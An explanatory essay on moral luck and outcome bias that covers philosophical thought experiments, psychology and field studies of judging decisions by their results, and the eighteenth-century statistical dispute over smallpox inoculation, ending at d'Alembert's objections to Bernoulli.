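If a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger, he has done something terrible even if the chamber is empty and she sleeps through it. Many people would add that he wronged her in particular, although she suffered no harm, because he risked her life for his own amusement and she had a claim that he not do so. On this view, the director wronged the people on the estate on the first day of the month, and the vessel's survival could not undo that.

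A sceptic can agree that the man was wicked but deny that he wronged the stranger, since she lost nothing. But the stranger seems to be the person he owes an apology, and she would have been entitled to stop him before anybody knew which chamber was loaded.

The main objection is that ordinary activities impose small risks on other people. A person who drives to a shop might kill a pedestrian, and a person who fries an egg in a block of flats might burn the building down. If every risk wronged everyone exposed to it, people would constantly wrong their neighbours. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) examines theories that give some moral reasons infinitely more weight than others, as in an absolute ban on killing. He argues that uncertainty threatens to make such theories irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical.

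If a ban on killing innocent people applies only when a death is certain, it almost never applies. If it applies to any chance of death, nobody may drive. If it applies only above some threshold, say 1 in 1,000, it allows a person to impose two separate risks of 1 in 1,500, even though together they exceed the threshold.

The objection refutes the claim that every risk wrongs somebody, but a more modest view is still possible. Drivers are also pedestrians, and nearly everyone benefits from a system that allows careful driving. The estate's residents, however, gained almost nothing from the director's gamble, and she could have repaired the vessel. Whether a risk wrongs people therefore depends on much the same things as whether it is acceptable: its size, the alternatives, who benefits and whether the people exposed agreed to it. Small risks to each person can still add up. With 8 billion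 people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

### What may be praised, excused and copied

Suppose a researcher has developed a vaccine against a disease that will otherwise kill 1 in 500 people in a village of 1,000. She is sure that it prevents the disease, but she thinks there is a 50% chance that the vaccine kills 1 in 50 of those who receive it. She tells the villagers that it is a vitamin injection and vaccinates all of them. The expected toll is 10 deaths, compared with 2 from the disease, but everyone survives.

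The villagers' survival is excellent evidence that the vaccine is safe. If it killed 1 in 50, the chance of no deaths among 1,000 people would be about 2 in a billion. Other doctors should now use the vaccine, which will prevent about 2,000 deaths for every million people vaccinated. They should not copy the way she tested it, because the next untested vaccine will have its own risks. A trial with 200 informed volunteers would have had a 98% chance of revealing a 1-in-50 risk of death. Judgments of vaccine pioneers such as Edward Jenner and Louis Pasteur should also separate the value of their vaccines from the way they tested them.

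People may praise the researcher for inventing the vaccine and be glad that she did, but Enoch and Marmor's account of praise counts against praising her decision to inject the villagers. They imagine two equally brave people, only one of whom happens to pass a drowning child and rescue it. The two are equally praiseworthy, but it makes sense to celebrate the rescuer because a concrete act gives others a model to follow. If praise is partly meant to make people imitate an act, praising the researcher's gamble would encourage other researchers to deceive their subjects.

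Nagel would allow us to blame her less than if 20 villagers had died. Enoch and Marmor would hold her equally blameworthy in both cases, though they could accept a lighter punishment when nobody dies. On Williams's view, she might have a basis for thinking she was justified, but the villagers could still resent her. A researcher planning the next experiment could not rely on that justification, because it is available only after a success.

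A researcher who ran the volunteer trial and lost two volunteers has a much better excuse. Enoch and Marmor describe a person who must pull one of two identical handles to save 100 people. The person picks the wrong one but is not at fault for their deaths. They note that a sound investor who loses her money is blameless but isn't entitled to get it back, so blame and payoff are separate questions. A town could therefore decline to blame an unlucky director and still make her company pay for the damage. It could also take back the $4 million from a lucky one, so that the next director has less to gain from running a cracked vessel.

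## Experiments and field studies on judging by results

Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether the outcome of a gamble changes how people judge the decision to take it, usually by describing the same decision with the same odds but two different endings. Economists have since looked for outcome bias in real situations where chance decided the result.

### The original experiments

Baron and Hershey's first case was a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would end the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead, and the operation succeeds in one version and kills him in the other. If the life expectancy of 70 applies to patients who survive surgery, he can expect about 13.8 more years with the operation (92% of 15) and 10 painful years without it.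 Surgery was therefore a reasonable choice in both versions, although Baron and Hershey chose the 8% death rate after pilot tests to make the decision look difficult.

Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Most of the decisions came in pairs that described the same case, once with a good result and once with a bad one. Students rated the decisions 0.70 points higher on average when the result was good. Each student saw both versions of a case, well apart in the list, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it. This probably shrank the effect, since students gave both versions the same rating in 46% of pairs. They rated the success higher in 44% of pairs and the failure higher in 9%.

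Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had still rated successes higher. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, yet all four had rated successes higher, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points.

Participants judging medical cases might suspect that the physician knew more than they had been told, so the third experiment used bets on a fair roulette wheel. Forty participants rated choices on a wider scale, from −30 to 30. In one case, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

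Raters also judged a choice more harshly when the rejected option would have turned out better. When the man took the certain $200, they rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. By the same logic, a plant director who repaired a cracked vessel would look worse if engineers later showed that it would have held without the repair.

The fourth experiment asked 29 students to predict how competent a physician would be in the future. Baron and Hershey told them that other staff performed the operations, so a death could not reflect on the physician's surgical skill. They also excluded students who thought outcomes were relevant to their predictions. The remaining students still rated the physician higher when the decision had turned out well, though only by 3.4 points out of 100.

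In the last experiment, the outcome conflicted with a real difference in skill. Each of 111 students in Baron's class imagined a partner who chooses a deck for both of them, and a red card wins each of them $20. One deck is an ordinary pack, half red, and the other has an unknown mix of red and black. In the main version, the partner first draws from the unknown deck, puts the card back and then switches to the ordinary deck. Some students read that both cards were red, and others that both were black.

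A red card is evidence that the mystery deck is mostly red. If every mix was equally likely at the start, the chance of another red card rises from 1/2 to about 2/3, so a partner who has just won should stay with the mystery deck. After a black card the chance falls to about 1/3, so a partner who has just lost should switch. This means the losing partner made the better second choice. Baron and Hershey then asked whether the students would let the partner choose for them again. Of the 29 who read about the winner, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

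### How large the effect is

Sriraj Aiyer and colleagues ran the preregistered replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, with the bypass case alone. They showed each participant only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer from memory. The gap between ratings of the decision after success and after failure was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. A standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. The gaps in 1988 were 0.53 and 0.21, but the two designs differ so much that the comparison is rough.

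*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger American survey that also included the bypass case. Its 2,058 participants answered the question twice, about four weeks apart. Oddly, participants who read that the operation succeeded also read that 8% of patients die from it, while those who read that the patient died saw a figure of 2%. The failed operation was therefore the safer one, and someone who judged by the odds should have rated it at least as highly as the successful one.

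| Physician's decision to operate | Participants | Stated mortality (success / death) | Average rating, success | Average rating, death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, first experiment | 20 | 8% / 8% | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* | 345 | 8% / 8% | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Toubia and colleagues, first answer | 2,058 | 8% / 2% | 1.66 | 0.88 |
| Toubia and colleagues, second answer | 2,058 | 8% / 2% | 1.64 | 1.04 |

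The mismatch makes the survey strong evidence that the bias exists, because participants preferred the riskier decision when it worked. The survey is a poor measure of the bias's size, though, because the difference in risk reduced the gaps of 0.78 and 0.60 by an amount that nobody measured.

In the two larger samples, the average rating stayed above zero even when the patient died, meaning that participants on average still thought the decision to operate was correct, only less clearly so. The outcome shifted ratings of a defensible decision, which is a weaker effect than making an indefensible one seem good. None of these studies described a choice as reckless as running the cracked vessel beside 200 people, so they don't show how much a success would improve people's judgment of such a choice.

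Aiyer and colleagues point out that neither they nor Baron and Hershey had a group that rated the decision without learning its outcome. The gap in ratings could therefore come mostly from people punishing failures, mostly from people rewarding successes, or from both. The second effect is the relevant one for past gambles that paid off, but these experiments cannot isolate it.

The replication also found different views on whether outcomes should count. In 1988, nearly everyone Baron and Hershey asked said that they should not. Aiyer and colleagues asked all their participants, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant that outcomes should definitely count. Only 44 people said that outcomes should not count. Those 44 still rated successes 0.75 points higher, but the size of that gap is very uncertain because the group was so small.

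Baron and Hershey's description of people who break their own rule therefore fits a small minority of the later sample. Most of the others seem to have followed a rule they endorse, though some may have taken "the outcome" to include results the physician could have expected beforehand. If they meant the actual result, telling them that they are doing this will not change their minds, and they would need an argument for why judging by results is a mistake.

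### Why people judge by results

One of the three mechanisms Baron and Hershey proposed for outcome bias is that an outcome draws attention to the arguments that fit it. A death on the operating table, for example, makes the risk of death seem a stronger objection to surgery. They tested this in their second experiment by asking 41 participants to rate the importance of arguments for and against each decision. Participants gave more weight to the arguments that matched the outcome when physicians had chosen surgery, but not when patients had made the same choice or when the decision concerned a cancer test. In the roulette study, the pattern appeared for results that happened but not for results the chooser had missed. Baron and Hershey could not explain the difference between physicians and patients, and concluded that attention accounts for at most part of the bias.

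They thought the most important mechanism was an overextended rule of thumb. Judging by results is reasonable when some of the facts are hidden, and people may keep doing it when they have all the facts. This explanation is plausible, but none of their experiments isolated it. The evidence for it is that some participants defended their ratings by appealing to the rule.

Others seemed to treat luck as a personal trait, which was the third proposal. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". If luck were a trait, it would make sense to prefer the lucky physician. Baron and Hershey mentioned this idea for completeness but did not test it.

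Participants may also have doubted the stated risk. Someone who hears that 8% of patients die, and then that this patient died, may suspect that he was sicker than average and that the physician should have noticed. Baron and Hershey accept that this could have happened in their experiments, but they still call the resulting judgment biased because the participants had no good reason to doubt the figure.

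The replication tested three further possible explanations for the bias. Aiyer and colleagues asked participants how much the outcome ought to matter, how responsible the decision-maker was, and whether most people would have made the same choice. Only the last helped to explain the bias, accounting for roughly 15% of it. Participants who read about a success thought the operation was a slightly more common choice. Aiyer and colleagues warn against making much of this exploratory analysis. Participants also held decision-makers more responsible for successes than for failures. Research on road accidents might suggest the opposite, since people hold a driver more responsible when the damage is worse.

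### Blame, and the missing odds

Nagel's puzzle about the lucky and unlucky drivers rests on the assumption that people, on reflection, blame the unlucky one more. Kneer and Machery (2019) tested this in *No Luck for Moral Luck*. When participants judged the lucky and the unlucky person side by side, most rated the two acts equally wrong and equally permissible, and the two people equally blameworthy. Their judgments about punishment depended more on the outcome. When separate groups each judged only one of the two people, the outcome affected all four judgments.

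Kneer and Machery traced the effect in the separate groups to beliefs about risk. People who read that harm had occurred thought it had been more probable, so they considered the person more negligent and judged him more harshly. If this is right, much of what looks like a belief in moral luck is hindsight bias. On reflection, most people side with Enoch and Marmor against Nagel about blame, though a majority of survey participants could be wrong about what blame requires.

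This does not account for Baron and Hershey's result, because they stated the probabilities, but it does show how much depends on stating them. People judging a smallpox inoculation or a nuclear test know only one ending and are not told the odds. They have to reconstruct the odds from memoirs, calculations and mortality records, already knowing that things went well. They are in the same position as Kneer and Machery's separate groups, where beliefs about risk shift with the ending, and outcome bias can then add to the error.

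Vignette experiments cannot show how much of a historical verdict is bias. Someone who says a past gamble was worth the risk may be rewarding the result, may have come to believe that the danger was smaller than it looked, or may have good evidence that it really was small. The experiments show that people can reward the result even when the other two explanations are ruled out.

These studies suggest a check that works on a single case. A judge can describe the same decision with a bad ending and ask whether he would still reach the same verdict, which recreates the side-by-side comparison. Considering the decision-maker's reasons may also help. Aiyer and colleagues report that Sezer and colleagues (2016) reduced outcome bias by making a decision-maker's intentions more prominent before participants gave their ratings.

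### Who is less prone to the bias

Earlier studies found outcome bias among physicians, even though they often see good decisions end badly. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) found that anaesthesiologists' ratings of colleagues' care depended on the patient's outcome, and Sacchi and Cherubini (2004) found the bias in doctors' judgments of their own diagnoses.

In *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues (2019) asked whether experience affects outcome bias. Their 181 participants ranged from medical students to attending physicians, the most senior group. In the simplest questions, a friend gives up a certain $10 to bet on a coin flip that pays, for example, $15 or nothing. Participants could tell good bets from bad ones, but they rated every kind of bet more highly when the friend won. Across all the bets, 86 participants favoured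 winners, 86 showed no bias and 9 favoured losers. Those who were more biased about bets also tended to be more biased about medical cases, with a correlation of 0.38, so some people seem more prone to outcome bias in general.

Senior doctors showed less bias than students. On a scale where the largest possible bias was 12 points, students averaged 1.8 on the bets and attending physicians 0.6. After Liaw and colleagues controlled for rank, older participants tended to show more bias, so age does not explain why senior doctors did better. A preference for rational or intuitive thinking predicted very little. Women showed more bias than men in the raw figures, but the sample had unusually many female students and few senior women, and the final models did not retain gender as a predictor. Those models explained only 8% of the variation in bias on the betting questions and 11% on the medical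 ones.

Liaw and colleagues suggest two explanations for the seniority result. Doctors may learn over their careers to judge a decision separately from its result, or they may become more confident and less willing to revise a first opinion. The second explanation would mean that seniority protects doctors from outcome bias without making them better judges. A survey taken at a single time cannot show which explanation is right.

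The study has other weaknesses. By mistake, the good bet that won offered a $40 prize and the good bet that lost offered $35, so the winner's choice was slightly better. The medical cases compared different patients having different operations, so some of the measured bias there may reflect ordinary medical opinion. Surgeons and anaesthetists showed no overall bias about one case, a risky hip replacement that succeeded, because they were more willing than other doctors to call it a bad idea.

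Toubia and colleagues ran a version of the test on language models. They built a "digital twin" of each person in their survey by giving a model (GPT-4.1-mini in the main analysis) that person's answers to hundreds of other questions and asking it to predict the rest. The human participants rated the physician's decision more favourably when the operation succeeded. The twins all rated the decision favourably, with no significant difference between the two outcomes.

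The model's task was to imitate people who have the bias, and on this question it failed, so the result is not evidence that it judges decisions well. The twins' answers also seemed to reflect far more trust in medicine than those of the people they imitated. About 45% of the people refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk, whereas only 4% of the twins refused it. A model that approves of nearly everything doctors do will look unbiased in a study of doctors' decisions. The bypass case has also been in print since 1988, so it may have been in the model's training data. A better test would use unfamiliar decisions, some of them plainly reckless, and compare the model's judgments of each decision after good and bad outcomes.

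### When chance decides a real result

Professionals, unlike survey participants, can lose a season or a company by judging badly. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015) studied coaches in the National Basketball Association, who choose a starting line-up for every game. A team that loses by one point has played almost as well as a team that wins by one, so the two results are nearly the same evidence about the line-up. Coaches were nevertheless more likely to change it after a narrow loss than after a narrow win, even when their team had been expected to lose and even when the loss came from things the team could not control.

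The coaches knew far more about their players than any outsider, but it is hard to see why they would gain private knowledge only when the last shot missed. A better defence is that a coach who expects the owner and the fans to judge him by results may change the line-up after a loss to show that he is doing something. In that case the owner and the fans would be biased, and the coach would be adapting to their bias.

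Football gives an even cleaner experiment, because when a shot hits the post, a few centimetres decide whether it goes in, and players cannot aim that finely. In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) compared players whose shots went in off the post with players whose shots, from similar positions, hit the post and stayed out. The scorers got better ratings from evaluators and better treatment from their managers, although both groups had, as far as anyone could tell, shown the same skill on those shots.

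Company boards reward luck too. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, studied changes in company performance that chief executives couldn't control, such as those caused by a rise in the price of oil. Executives' pay rose as much for a dollar of lucky profit as for a dollar of profit in general. This is weaker evidence of outcome bias than it appears, because a board might know that the profit came from the oil price and reward it anyway. Bertrand and Mullainathan's explanation is that some executives have gained control of the process that sets their pay and use good times as cover for raises. They also found that better-governed firms paid less for luck.

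These studies don't need to state the odds of success, as the vignettes do, because chance assigned nearly identical performers to success and failure. Historians almost never have such a comparison. There was only one first atomic test, for example, and there is no matched group of similar tests that narrowly failed.

### Near misses

Several experiments suggest that many people in the plant director's position would feel safer after a near miss, such as finding that the crack had grown almost through the wall, even though it ought to worry them.

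Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and the one who failed much lower. Counting a near miss as a success matters especially in an organisation like NASA, which lost two space shuttles after earlier flights had returned with the same kind of damage.

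In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley had participants choose how much risk to take. Everyone saw the same data about failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often because the danger felt smaller to them.

Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people could feel safer after a run of trials without harm and still accept the official probability of harm. Feeling safer might have been sensible, since such a run is some evidence that the risk is low, but then their estimate of the probability should have fallen too. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from associations and the estimate from rules, so one can change without the other. The neighbour who accepts that the vessel had a 10% chance of bursting and thinks the director was right anyway may be in much the same state of mind.

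Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. When a falling tree narrowly misses a house, for example, the owner can conclude from the same facts that the house is in a safe spot or that it was nearly destroyed.

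*Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) reports that in earlier hurricane and flood studies by the same researchers, professional risk experts, like the general public, became less protective after a near miss.

Organisations may be able to do better than individuals. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study by Peter Madsen and colleagues of in-flight anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010. NASA recognised more of them as near misses when its leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed how much the project mattered. Madsen says people overlook near misses because "we tend to over-weigh what happened instead of what could have happened". An organisation must still act on the near misses it recognises, but it has no reason to investigate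 one it has recorded as a success.

### Choosing with the verdict in mind

People may choose differently if they know that others will judge them, or that they will judge themselves, by results. Lewis and Simmons (2020) call this "prospective outcome bias" in their paper of that name. They first checked that people expect to feel better about a decision when a success follows it, even if the decision did not cause the success.

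In one experiment, participants imagined a raffle with 100 tickets and a $200 prize. One group held 60 tickets and the other held 30, and both bought 10 more for $10. The extra tickets added 10 percentage points to the chance of winning, so they were worth $20 on average and were a good deal for both groups. The winning number was 50, so the people with 60 tickets would have won without the extra ones, and the people with 30 lost even with them. The winners still thought more highly of the purchase.

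Lewis and Simmons infer that people will pay more to improve their chances when they already expect to succeed, because they expect to feel good about the money afterwards. They model what someone will pay as a weighted average:

willingness to pay = (1 − w) × (gain in expected value) + w × (final expected value)

The weight w measures how far the expected result, as opposed to the improvement itself, drives the choice. Suppose w is 0.2 and the prize is $10. Raising the chance of winning from 80% to 90% is worth $1, but the person will pay 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $9 = $2.60. Raising it from 10% to 20% is also worth $1, but the person will pay only 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $2 = $1.20. (The formula gives absurd answers for tiny improvements, so they let w shrink towards zero as the improvement does.)

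Lewis and Simmons had confidently predicted that people would care more about improving poor chances, but a pilot study found the opposite. They then found the preference for improving good chances across a series of preregistered experiments, in laboratory choices with real incentives and in a range of everyday decisions. It persisted when people knew they would learn whether their decision had made a difference, which counts against the explanation that they were avoiding regret. The preference was strongest among participants who expected to judge most by outcomes.

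The model has an unpleasant implication for pressure vessels, although these experiments did not test decisions about them. A repair that raises the chance of a safe month from 80% to 90% prevents 20 expected deaths among the 200 neighbours, and so does one that raises it from 10% to 20%. A director with this bias would pay more for the first repair. She would be least willing to spend money on safety when a burst was most likely, because she would expect the vessel to fail even after the repair.

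## Mortality figures and the eighteenth-century dispute over smallpox inoculation

Researchers can tell the participants in an experiment the odds, but parents deciding whether to inoculate a child against smallpox in the 1720s had little but hearsay until a few doctors began to count deaths and publish the totals. In 1760 two of Europe's leading mathematicians quarrelled over what such figures could justify. Their arguments survive in print, so readers can judge them by what people knew at the time.

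Inoculation, also called variolation, was deliberate infection with live smallpox. An inoculator took matter from a patient's pustules and put it into a cut in the skin of someone who had never had the disease. That person usually had a mild case and was then immune for life. People in China and India had long done this when Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, the wife of a British ambassador to Constantinople, introduced the practice to England in 1721. (Vaccination, which uses the much milder cowpox, came at the end of the century.)

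Some inoculated people developed severe smallpox and died within weeks. Those with mild cases could still give others the full disease. *On Infection from Inoculated Small Pox*, an 1811 letter to a medical journal, describes the 1796 inoculation of a child whose parents kept a shop in a small court. Seventeen people caught smallpox from the child, and eight died.

Refusing inoculation was dangerous too, but the danger was spread over years. Smallpox caused roughly 1 death in 13, mostly among children, and left many survivors scarred or blind. Körner's *Mathematics and Smallpox* quotes Voltaire, who wrote that people on the Continent thought the English "fools and madmen" for giving their children a certain disease to prevent an uncertain one.

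### Boston in 1721

A ship brought smallpox to Boston in the spring of 1721. By the following February, 5,759 of the town's roughly 10,600 people had caught it and 844 had died. Cotton Mather, a Puritan minister, had heard of inoculation from Onesimus, an African man he enslaved, and had read about it in the journal of the Royal Society, London's scientific academy. He supported the physician Zabdiel Boylston, who began inoculating people in the summer of 1721, starting with his own child and a Black servant. According to the James Lind Library, which publishes histories of medical testing, Boylston inoculated 247 people in 1721 and 1722, and 6 of them died. The death rate was 2.4% among those he inoculated and 14.7% among those who caught smallpox in the town.

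Boylston had neither figure when he started. He had reports from Turkey, including a 1713 letter in which the physician Emanuel Timoni claimed that thousands of people in Constantinople had been inoculated over eight years and none had died of smallpox. If the risk there had been 2.4%, the chance that even 1,000 people would all survive was about 3 in 100 billion. Either Turkish inoculation was much safer than Boylston's or some deaths had gone uncounted. Boylston had some reason to expect a low risk, and a strong reason to act, because the epidemic was already killing people around him. But the first two people he inoculated were a child and a servant, who could not easily have refused.

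William Douglass, a physician with a degree from Utrecht, was the leading opponent of inoculation. He argued that it had made the epidemic spread faster. *On the Contagion of Inoculated Small-Pox*, another letter of 1811, defends him and repeats his evidence, a comparison with Boston's epidemic nineteen years earlier. That epidemic had spread gradually over ten to twelve months, many people had escaped it, and fewer than 400 had died.

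The comparison is weak because epidemics varied enormously even without inoculation. Captain John Osborne, who went into Boston to be inoculated, wrote that smallpox had reached most parts of the town by July, around the time Boylston started inoculating. Douglass was still right that an inoculated person could infect others, and nobody in Boston had counted how many people caught the disease that way.

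### Jurin's tallies in London

James Jurin, a physician and mathematician who was secretary of the Royal Society, published Osborne's account. He added it to *A Letter to the Learned Dr. Caleb Cotes-Worth*, a paper in the society's journal volume for 1722–23 that compared the dangers of inoculation and naturally caught smallpox.

Caroline, Princess of Wales, had already arranged a trial in London. She wanted to have her daughters inoculated but was unsure that it was safe, so she persuaded George I to pardon six condemned prisoners if they agreed to be inoculated first. All six survived. One of the women then nursed a child with smallpox and shared the child's bed for six weeks without falling ill. Inoculation was an excellent bet for a prisoner who would otherwise hang, though consent given under a death sentence carries little weight.

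The prisoners' survival was weak evidence that inoculation was safe. By the bound described earlier, six survivals exclude only a risk above 39%. The chance of all six surviving was about 89% if inoculation killed 2% of people, and about 29% if it was as deadly as natural smallpox in England, so their survival was only about three times as likely at the lower risk.

Jurin needed larger numbers. He listed 182 people inoculated in England. Opponents said two of them had died of it, while supporters blamed other causes. Jurin counted both deaths against inoculation "to avoid dispute", which gave a risk of 1 in 91. He did the same with the Boston deaths that Mather had explained away, and got a risk of 1 in 60.

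For natural smallpox, he counted 65,079 deaths among 903,798 burials in 42 years of London records, or about 1 in 14. Many of the other dead were babies who had probably died before they could catch it. He removed these deaths, 386 in every 1,000, which left 72 smallpox deaths among 614, or about 2 in 17.

This let him answer the popular argument that it was madness to risk inoculation against a disease one might never catch. Suppose 2 of 17 people die of smallpox. If all 17 catch it, the risk for each is 2 in 17. If 7 never catch it, the risk for the other 10 is 1 in 5. Either way, someone who doesn't know whether he will catch it has a 2 in 17 chance of dying of it.

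He also used house-to-house surveys in Yorkshire, Chichester and Haverfordwest, which found 856 deaths among 4,626 cases. Over the next few years he gathered more reports and asked inoculators for each patient's name, age and result, as the James Lind Library's *James Jurin* describes. John Gaspar Scheuchzer continued the work after Jurin left his post, and Benjamin Franklin later published figures from another Boston epidemic.

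| Record | Inoculated | Died after inoculation | Natural cases | Died of natural smallpox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 1721–22 | 247 | 6 (2.4%) | 5,759 | 844 (14.7%) |
| Jurin's letter, England | 182 | 2 (1.1%) | 4,626 | 856 (18.5%) |
| Jurin's total to 1725 | 481 | 10 (2.1%) | 17,151 | 2,848 (16.6%) |
| Scheuchzer's total to 1728 | 897 | 17 (1.9%) | 18,229 | 3,008 (16.5%) |
| Franklin, white Bostonians, 1750s | 1,974 | 23 (1.2%) | 5,059 | 452 (8.9%) |
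| Franklin, Black Bostonians, 1750s | 139 | 7 (5.0%) | 485 | 62 (12.8%) |

Hektoen International (2017) cites Scheuchzer's wider count of every inoculation known to the Royal Society, with 26 deaths among 1,087 people. That is 2.4%, the same as Boylston's rate.

Jurin at first suggested that careful inoculators might lose no patients at all, if the two disputed deaths had other causes. But 180 survivals could rule out only a death rate above about 1 in 60, and three years later his own total was one death in 48 inoculations.

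### What biased the comparison

Isaac Massey, apothecary to Christ's Hospital in London, objected in 1723 that inoculated patients and people who caught smallpox naturally were not alike. English inoculators selected their patients carefully, and most of the early ones came from the upper classes, while natural smallpox also killed the poor and neglected. Massey believed that, with equally good care, only about 1 in 40 people would die of natural smallpox. If he was right, inoculation, which killed 1 in 48, was a bad bet for a rich family, since an uninoculated child might never catch the disease.

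Massey's principle was sound, and modern trials follow it by assigning patients at random, but his figure was a guess. Better nursing would have had to cut the death rate to about a seventh of the rate in Jurin's surveys. Jurin could have tested this by counting smallpox deaths among families of the same rank as those who chose inoculation. That would have been far more useful than another thousand cases from the general population.

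In Boston, by contrast, Jurin reported that inoculators had taken patients from 1 to 70 years old, weak as well as strong, and even women in childbed, because the natural disease was so close. Osborne described five deaths. One woman broke out in smallpox on the third day, so she had probably caught it before the operation. Two others, a brother and sister, were already in very poor health, and a fourth was a servant whom a sick household had left in a cold upper room.

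Some deaths after inoculation had other causes. In the life table that Daniel Bernoulli later used, about 1 in 430 four-year-olds died of something other than smallpox in any given month. Such deaths were too few to explain a death rate of 1 in 48, but they made up a larger share of deaths after inoculation as the procedure became safer.

The most serious gap was that Jurin counted only the inoculated patients' own deaths. If a patient infected a neighbour who died, that death counted as natural smallpox, which made inoculation look safer and the natural disease look deadlier. Nobody recorded how many such deaths there were, but if one inoculation in fifty had led to one, the true toll would have been about double Jurin's figure.

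### Bernoulli's model of 1760

The Swiss mathematician and physician Bernoulli was in Basel when colleagues read his paper to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in the spring of 1760. *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004) reprints it in English with a modern commentary. Jurin had compared two risks of death, but Bernoulli wanted to know how much longer people would live if nobody caught natural smallpox, and how many deaths from inoculation would be acceptable in exchange.

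Daniel Bernoulli assumed that, at any age, smallpox attacks 1 in n of those who have not yet had it each year and kills 1 in m of those it attacks. He also assumed that survivors are immune for life. He set both n and m at 8.

Let A be the number of people still alive at age x, out of a group born together, and s the number of these who have never had smallpox. In a short time dx, (s/n)dx of them catch it and (s/mn)dx die of it. The group as a whole loses −dA people to all causes, so −dA − (s/mn)dx die of something else. People who have not had smallpox suffer a share s/A of those other deaths. The number who have never had smallpox therefore falls by

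−ds = (s/n)dx + (s/A) × (−dA − (s/mn)dx)

Bernoulli solved this by working with the ratio q = A/s, for which the equation becomes

dq/dx = (mq − 1)/(mn)

Everyone starts life without having had smallpox, so q is 1 at birth. This gives

s = mA / ((m − 1)e^(x/n) + 1)

and, with both values set at 8,

s = 8A / (7e^(x/8) + 1)

The death rate from other diseases drops out of the formula, so Bernoulli needed only the number alive at each age. He took this from the astronomer Edmund Halley's table for the city of Breslau, and assumed that 1,300 births would leave 1,000 children alive at the age of one. At five, 732 are alive. By the formula, 416 of them have never had smallpox, and the other 316 have had it and recovered. In the following year about 48 more catch it and 6 die of it. By the age of 24 smallpox has killed about 98 of the original 1,300, close to the 1 in 13 recorded in several cities.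 Bernoulli chose his values to suit what he knew of the disease, so this agreement is reassuring but not an independent test.

He then removed smallpox from the table. Smallpox kills 17 children in the first year, so without it 1,017 would reach the age of one instead of 1,000. Other diseases kill 133 in 1,000 during the second year, or about 135 in 1,017. Continuing in this way, he found that 644 people would reach the age of 25 instead of 565.

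Finally, he added up the years lived by the whole group and divided by 1,300, once counting deaths from inoculation at birth and once leaving them out. The row for 1 in 48 in the table below applies his method to Jurin's total for 1725.

| Inoculation at birth kills | Average length of life | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 26 years 7 months | none |
| Nobody | 29 years 9 months | 3 years 2 months |
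| 1 in 200 | 29 years 7 months | 3 years |
| 1 in 48 | 29 years 2 months | 2 years 6 months |
| 100 in 943 | 26 years 7 months | none |

Bernoulli called a death rate of 1 in 200 from inoculation "the very worst case". This was too confident, since Franklin had published a rate of about 1 in 86 for white Bostonians the year before, and Bernoulli admitted that the risk might be higher for babies. But the error hardly matters to his conclusion, because inoculation would have had to kill more than 1 newborn in 10 to reduce average life expectancy.

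Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002), in *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*, use eighteenth-century data to test Bernoulli's assumption that the yearly chance of catching smallpox and the chance of dying from it once infected were the same at every age. But both varied with age. In Verona smallpox was deadliest for the very young and for adults, and mildest at about 15. In The Hague the yearly chance of catching it was highest at about 7. Dietz and Heesterbeek also doubt that the risk of dying of smallpox was independent of the risk of dying of other diseases. If smallpox tended to kill children who were already frail, removing it would have saved fewer years of life than Bernoulli calculated.

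Bernoulli's use of the break-even point is more troubling. He argued that inoculation would benefit society even if it killed 100 newborns in 943. At that rate it would kill about 138 of the 1,300 babies, more than smallpox would ever have killed. But 576 people would reach the age of 25 instead of 565, and Bernoulli was content that "the loss would fall solely on children useless to the State". He had shown that average lifespan was unaffected, but he ignored who would lose years of life and who would gain them.

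### D'Alembert's objections

Jean Le Rond d'Alembert, a mathematician and the scientific editor of the *Encyclopédie*, attacked Bernoulli's paper at the Academy in November 1760. He published his criticism in 1761, five years before the full paper appeared. Bernoulli was furious and told his friend Leonhard Euler that he had decided to read nothing more by d'Alembert.

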